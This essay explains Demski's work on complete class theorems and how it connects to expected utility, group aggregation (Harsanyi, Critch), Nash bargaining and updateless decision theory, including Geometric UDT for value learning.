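- *Reflective stability*: suppose the agent must choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios with known probabilities. If some candidate would bring about the same chances of each outcome as the agent itself would in every scenario, the agent's choice must lead to the same overall chances as appointing that candidate.

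According to the theorem, a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable if and only if it maximizes expected utility, breaking any ties with a second utility function, any remaining ties with a third, and so on until only one lottery is left.

The proof relies on the fact that choosing a successor is itself a scenario. Suppose an agent rejects a lottery that differs from its choice by some shift in the probabilities, and in another scenario rejects one that differs by the opposite shift. Then there are two succession problems that offer identical lists of lotteries, with the like-minded candidate first on one list and second on the other. The agent must choose the same lottery from both lists, so in one of the problems it fails to perpetuate its own behaviour. A reflectively stable agent therefore never rejects opposite shifts. All the shifts it rejects lie on one side of a hyperplane,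 and the direction perpendicular to that hyperplane gives the utilities.

This removes one of Demski's inputs but relies on another, since the probabilities in every lottery are given. The result is therefore more an alternative to the VNM theorem than to Wald's. It also depends on how the agent would behave in every conceivable succession problem, and the post acknowledges that we rarely choose our own successors, just as we rarely meet money pumps. The hope is that something similar applies to thinking, since choosing a plan now is a little like choosing who will act later.

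The main objection in the comments is about what counts as an outcome. If a description of the outcome includes the action, as it does in Jeffrey's theory, the first axiom is trivially true. If outcomes are only what the action brings about, the axiom is false of anyone who wants to climb a mountain for its own sake, or to stretch their legs after a long flight. The reply was that outcomes can be any categories, as long as every outcome can occur with every action. Someone who counts the climb as part of the outcome would then have to allow for a scenario in which they climb the mountain and the outcome is that they didn't climb it. The reply contained two concessions, that including actions in outcomes breaks the theorem and that theorems about behaviour alone can't fully describe human values.

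### Acting as if one had a prior

Even if we grant all of Demski's inputs, the conclusion may require very little, as an example in Carlsmith's essay shows. A farmer who values only apples is on either a normal farm or a weird one. On the normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On the weird farm, planting apples yields only carrots, and planting carrots yields five apples. She is 99% sure that she is on the normal farm, so planting apples has an expected utility of 9.9 and planting carrots 0.05.

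Planting carrots is still admissible, because nothing else does as well on the weird farm. It is Bayes-optimal for someone who gives the normal farm a probability of at most ⅓. So if the farmer plants carrots, her choice is optimal under some prior, but not under her own. The theorem doesn't require her to maximize expected utility with the probabilities she actually has. Taylor had similarly argued in the comments on *Complete Class* that an admissible choice can be *rationalized* as maximizing a weighted sum even if the agent didn't arrive at it that way. Demski basically agreed.

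Demski distinguishes belief from willingness to bet, so it would be odd for him to resolve this problem by saying that the farmer's real probabilities are whichever ones fit her behaviour. That would equate her beliefs with her willingness to plant carrots.

The theorem does constrain which choices she can combine. Suppose a neighbour also offers her a choice of two gifts. The first is six apples if the farm is normal, and the second is six apples if it is weird. If she plants carrots and picks the first gift, she gets six apples on the normal farm and five on the weird one. Planting apples and picking the second gift would give her ten and six, so she has made a mistake whatever she believes. She can't act as if the normal farm were improbable when planting and probable when choosing the gift. But planting carrots and picking the second gift is admissible, even if she is 99% sure that the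 farm is normal.

Carlsmith's other worry is that admissibility may be too easy to achieve. Any pattern of random twitching is admissible if one of the possible worlds contains gods who reward exactly that pattern as highly as possible. On the farm, doing nothing yields no apples and is a mistake. But it becomes admissible if we add a third world, in which gods give a thousand apples to a farmer who does nothing and none to one who plants. It is then also Bayes-optimal for anyone who gives the third world a probability of 1%, however they divide the rest between the two farms. Nothing in the theorem excludes such worlds or makes them improbable, so what it forbids depends on which worlds someone has listed beforehand.

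Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of expected utility. In small examples, admissibility rules out a significant share of the policies, and he finds the match with expected utility at least somewhat interesting. Admissibility is also an unusually clear requirement of rationality, so even a loose equivalence with it makes expected utility more attractive. How much admissibility rules out varies a good deal. In the original farm example, which has two worlds, it excludes doing nothing and every mixture that includes doing nothing, but permits apples, carrots and every mixture of the two.

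## Groups, and agents that are part of their world

The proof of the complete class theorem needs a list of numbers for each option, but the numbers don't have to belong to different worlds. Demski therefore also reads the mathematics with each number belonging to a person.

### Worlds read as people

Suppose Alice and Bob must choose together from the same actions, (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the first number is now Alice's utility and the second is Bob's. Moving to a dominating option is what economists call a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A fair coin toss between the last two actions gives each of them an expected utility of 5.5, so both prefer it to (2, 2). By the same hyperplane argument as before, any choice that allows no Pareto improvement maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with the weights taking the place of the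 prior.

Demski notes that this is very similar to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that the preferences of each member and of the group satisfy the VNM axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The complete class version doesn't assume that the group has coherent preferences, but its conclusion is weaker. Harsanyi's group uses the same weights for every decision, while a group that only avoids Pareto improvements within each separate decision may use different weights each time. Such a group can miss improvements that trade one decision against another, as the farmer did by planting carrots and picking the wrong gift.

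Demski considers Harsanyi's theorem the best justification for utilitarianism. Jessica Taylor objected that utilitarians normally count equal benefits to different people equally, but the theorem doesn't require this. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfy it as well as equal ones. Demski edited the post to compare the weights to a prior. He argues that a group can have further reasons to prefer equal weights, just as an agent can have further reasons to spread its probabilities widely.

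Equal weights also require a common unit of utility. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences, and if we also divide her weight by ten, the group makes the same choices. So "equal weight" has no clear meaning until we decide how to compare her utilities with Bob's. A single agent faces the same problem if we use the VNM theorem to derive its utilities separately in each world, as Demski proposes. The prior then reflects both how probable a world is and how much the agent cares about what happens there.

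### Members who disagree about the facts

Andrew Critch, also at MIRI, had studied groups whose members differ in both beliefs and utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), he considers two players who share a machine and must choose its policy before it observes anything.

In Demski's notation, F(x|θ) was the probability of observation x in world θ. If θ is a person, it becomes the probability that this person gives to x. As in the case of a single agent, each observation contributes a separate term to the weighted sum, so after observing x the machine should take the action a that maximizes

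Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(uᵢ | x, a).

Here wᵢ is the starting weight of member i, Pᵢ(x) is the probability member i gave to x, and the last factor is the utility member i expects from a after x. The machine evaluates each member's interests using that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability the member gave to what happened.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and every day Alice gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.2. After one rainy day their weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when we rescale them to add up to 1. After a second rainy day they are about 0.94 and 0.06. If the second day is dry instead, the weights become equal again. The weights measure how much influence Alice and Bob each have, but we update them with the same arithmetic as in Bayes' theorem.

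Critch uses the example of a robot dividing a cake to explain why fixed weights are inadequate. The whole cake is worth 30 to each player, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each player expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from half. This policy amounts to a bet, since neither player cares about the colour. But a robot with fixed, equal weights always halves the cake, because it would give Alice all of it only if her weight were above ⅔. With Critch's rule, a red cake raises her weight to 0.9, so she gets the whole cake.

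They can't both be right to expect 27, though. Whatever the colour, one player gets 30 and the other nothing, while half each would be worth 40 in total. An onlooker who thinks both colours equally likely expects the bet to give each player only 15. So the players' unanimous approval is a weaker reason to choose the bet than if they shared their beliefs. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she may want to revise her forecast first, or to trade some of her weight for his information.

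*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives Harsanyi's weighted sum as the special case in which the members share their beliefs. The members then agree on the probability of every observation, so their relative weights never change. Critch and Russell's paper contains the same error as Demski's edited theorem, because it allows weights of zero. Critch's earlier paper avoids the error with a looser definition, which rules out a policy only if another is better for both players.

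### Betting one's vote

Demski jokingly calls the result "Critch's Futarchy theorem". *Futarchy* is economist Robin Hanson's proposed form of government, in which citizens vote on what they want and betting markets predict which policies will achieve it. By Demski's account, people who bet badly in Hanson's system lose money, and with it some influence over how the government pursues its goals, but their values still count equally. In Critch's scheme, which he doesn't propose as a form of government, people bet their votes. Demski argues that Hanson's version could be improved in ways every member would welcome in advance.

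Demski worries that this is harsh. He suggests that people wouldn't bet away everything, and that the others would want to look after anyone who did. The cake example supports the first suggestion up to a point. If each player is only 60% sure about the colour, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.6, and the robot still cuts the cake in half. But if the robot makes two such observations before cutting and both favour Alice, her weight rises to 0.69 and Bob gets nothing.

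A commenter asked whether people with unusual preferences and crazy beliefs would eventually have no say. Demski said they would, and that this might be too harsh. Someone who gets nothing from the group has no reason to cooperate with it. However, people would look for ways around a rule against betting everything away, and giving the losers new votes would weaken the incentive to forecast well. The scheme also gives each member a single weight, so a bad weather forecaster loses influence over everything else too. Demski thought keeping separate scores for separate subjects would be sensible in practice.

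### Bargains and the weights that fit them

Taylor's point that a weighted sum may fit a choice without having produced it was originally about groups. Her example was John Nash's bargaining solution. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

Suppose Alice and Bob both get nothing if they fail to agree. One option gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, and the other gives Alice 0 and Bob 5. They can choose between them with a coin of any bias. If the first option has probability p, the product of their expected gains is 10p × 5(1 − p). This is largest when p is ½, so they toss a fair coin, and Alice expects 5 and Bob 2.5.

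The weights that fit this choice are ⅓ for Alice and ⅔ for Bob. But with those weights the total is the same for every bias of the coin, so they don't single out a fair coin. If the second option were worth 20 to Bob instead of 5, the solution would still be a fair coin, but the weights would be ⅔ for Alice and ⅓ for Bob. Alice and Bob can strike the bargain without knowing the weights. Critch acknowledges that the weights may fit a range of policies, some of which leave a player worse off than if they had reached no agreement.

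Taylor added that this was also a criticism of Bayesianism. Demski accepted the point and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would lead to.

### From groups back to the single agent

Demski ends *Complete Class* by proposing to study more complicated models of collective choice, including voting theory and perhaps mechanism design (the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good collective results), and then apply the lessons to individual agents. In the comments, he gives the example of bargaining with people who have different notions of fairness. Someone who accepts every improvement, however small their share, encourages others to offer them very little. It can therefore make sense to refuse a Pareto improvement, and Demski saw this as a possible starting point for a non-Bayesian decision theory. He later suggested thinking of rationality as the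 process of taking improvements rather than the point where none remain. An agent may develop a utility function over time through this process.

MIRI had its own reasons to want a different theory. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that two standard formulations of decision theory can't describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate. Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, explained that MIRI worked on the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals and coordination revealed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not because it was trying to make AI systems follow a decision theory. Many of the puzzles concern agents that are part of the world they act in. The theorem about groups assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its environment, which Critch lists as a limitation. The assumption fails if someone can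 copy or simulate the machine.

Newcomb's problem, which the post doesn't discuss, shows the difficulty. You may take a closed box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the worlds are "box full" and "box empty", taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000 in each world, so it dominates. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

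The worlds could instead specify how the predictor responds to each policy:

| World | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Full only for people who take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only for people who take both | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither policy dominates. For someone who rules out the last world and cares only about average winnings, taking one box is Bayes-optimal if the first world is more than 0.1% likely. The complete class theorem applies to both descriptions but doesn't determine which to use. Dominance is a good reason to change policy only if the change leaves the world as it was, and in Newcomb's problem people dispute whether it does.

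In *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, an agent selects the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows it whatever happens. A common test case is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Someone who sees tails and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an agent following UDT pays.

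The complete class theorem also ranks whole policies, so it fits UDT well. But the further step from the best policy to ordinary updating fails, because it assumes that the payoff after each observation depends only on the action taken then. Here, the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

### Garrabrant's doubts

Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, was pessimistic about the project in a 2017 comment on the first post of the series. He divided decision theory into expected utility theory, which he thought people already understood well, and the much harder theory of agents that are part of their world. He didn't expect reworking the details of the first to help much with the second.

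Demski's hopes rested partly on *logical induction*, a 2016 theory by Garrabrant, Critch and others about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It weakens the Dutch book requirement to suit reasoners with limited computing power. The eventual goal of *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* was likewise to relax the classical assumptions for agents with limited processing power. Garrabrant replied that weakening the Dutch book requirement had helped because reasoning about unproved mathematics is partly doing probability theory with limited resources. Being part of the world is a different problem from having too little computing power to maximize expected utility.

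Demski answered that he didn't understand expected utility well enough himself, because its foundations were less solid than he would like. An argument justifying probability and utility together seemed within reach, and the parts that were hard to justify might point to an importantly different theory. The most he concretely hoped for was a decision theory for agents that are uncertain about mathematics and don't come into conflict with their own later decisions. He didn't expect a full theory of agents that are part of their world.

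In 2018 Garrabrant made an objection that bears on dominance. He pictures the world as a network of facts, with arrows showing which facts influence which, and you as one point in it. You observe the facts that influence you and control the facts that you influence. He calls the rest *space-like separated* from you, a term from relativity for events that can't affect each other. In his view, the usual arguments for probability apply only to facts of this kind. According to those arguments, someone who breaks the laws of probability could predict better in every world, which assumes that the prediction doesn't change the world.

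His example of a fact you control is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". It is true if you assign it less than ½, and false otherwise. Under the squared-error penalty of Taylor's coin, your best choice is exactly ½, which gives a penalty of ¼. The sentence is then false, which looks like a reason to lower the probability, but lowering it makes the sentence true. The proof relied on each forecast having a fixed penalty in each world, as it did with the coin.

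In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski said it would be interesting to formalize this argument. Another commenter thought that he and Garrabrant overestimated the usefulness of probabilities, since UDT can work with only a utility function over combinations of what happens in all the worlds. Demski replied that people would still justify such a theory by Pareto improvements, whether they spoke of probabilities or of how much an agent cares about each world. He saw the open question as whether the complete class theorem makes sense at all when an agent reasons about sentences that refer to the agent.

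### Later uses of the theorem

Some later writers used dominance to predict which agents will exist. *Selection Theorems* defines a *selection theorem* as one that describes what kind of agent natural selection, machine learning or a competitive market will tend to produce. A September 2021 survey of selection theorems, which links to Demski's post, explains how coherence theorems can serve this purpose. If some other strategy always beats the incoherent ones, and the selection process can find it, then selection should favour coherent agents. Even an agent that no one can persuade to change might lose out to a better one. But this argument works only if the better strategy is available, and it doesn't apply to worlds in which no selection has taken place.

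Demski returned to the analogy with groups in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an August 2024 post about UDT's trouble with learning. Suppose a UDT agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update normally. The agent will then refuse to pay Omega even after finding itself on Earth, because of lizards it now knows it will never meet. Demski suggests treating the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. The complete class argument still supplies a prior that fits the result, but that prior's weights depend on the bargain, so the agent may not treat a fair coin as fifty-fifty.

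In his example, Omega asks for $100 up to five times, all based on the same coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends up with 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads and 500 − 100k on tails. Ordinary UDT pays all five times. Demski instead maximizes the product of the two amounts, which is 6.15 million for two payments, 6.1 million for three and 0 for five, so the agent pays twice. The prior that fits this choice gives heads a probability of 1/101. Under that prior, any number of payments is equally good, so once again the weights could not have produced the choice.

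The example assumes that both sides get $0 if they don't reach an agreement. If they could instead keep their $500 by refusing, the tails side would have no reason to agree to any payment. Demski admits this difficulty and imagines the payments as part of some larger bargain.

*Geometric UDT*, from November 2025, turns the idea into a proposal for an AI that must learn human values. Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI will soon find out which. It can fill the world with rainbows, worth 100 if humans value rainbows, or with puppies, worth 90 if they value puppies. If each set of values applies only to the world in which it is correct, UDT makes whatever humans turn out to value. But suppose each set also applies to what the AI would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows then has an expected utility of ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while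 making what humans value has ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

Demski's solution is a Nash bargain between the two hypotheses, in which the fallback is what each would get from an AI that updates on the evidence. Here that AI makes what humans value, and no other policy is better for both hypotheses, so the bargain selects the same policy. Demski cites complete class theorems to show that such a bargain always maximizes expected utility under some prior. In this example, that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 and puppies 10/19, and he calls it a "fair" prior, as opposed to the AI's honest one. The method now incorporates Taylor's objection, because the prior is derived from the bargain and only describes its result.

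A commenter objected that if neither set of values cares which world is real, the AI might as well make rainbows, which are easier. Demski agreed that this would be right if people wanted an even mixture of the two. But if the probabilities express uncertainty about what people truly value, always making rainbows is an avoidable disaster in one of the two cases.

The method fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy can then benefit both, so the product of the gains can't rise above zero. If the AI considers so many hypotheses that every one has an exact opposite, no Pareto improvements exist. Demski thinks this will often happen with machine learning, and that the AI would then need another standard, perhaps Pareto optimality for only a coalition of hypotheses chosen to include human values with very high probability.
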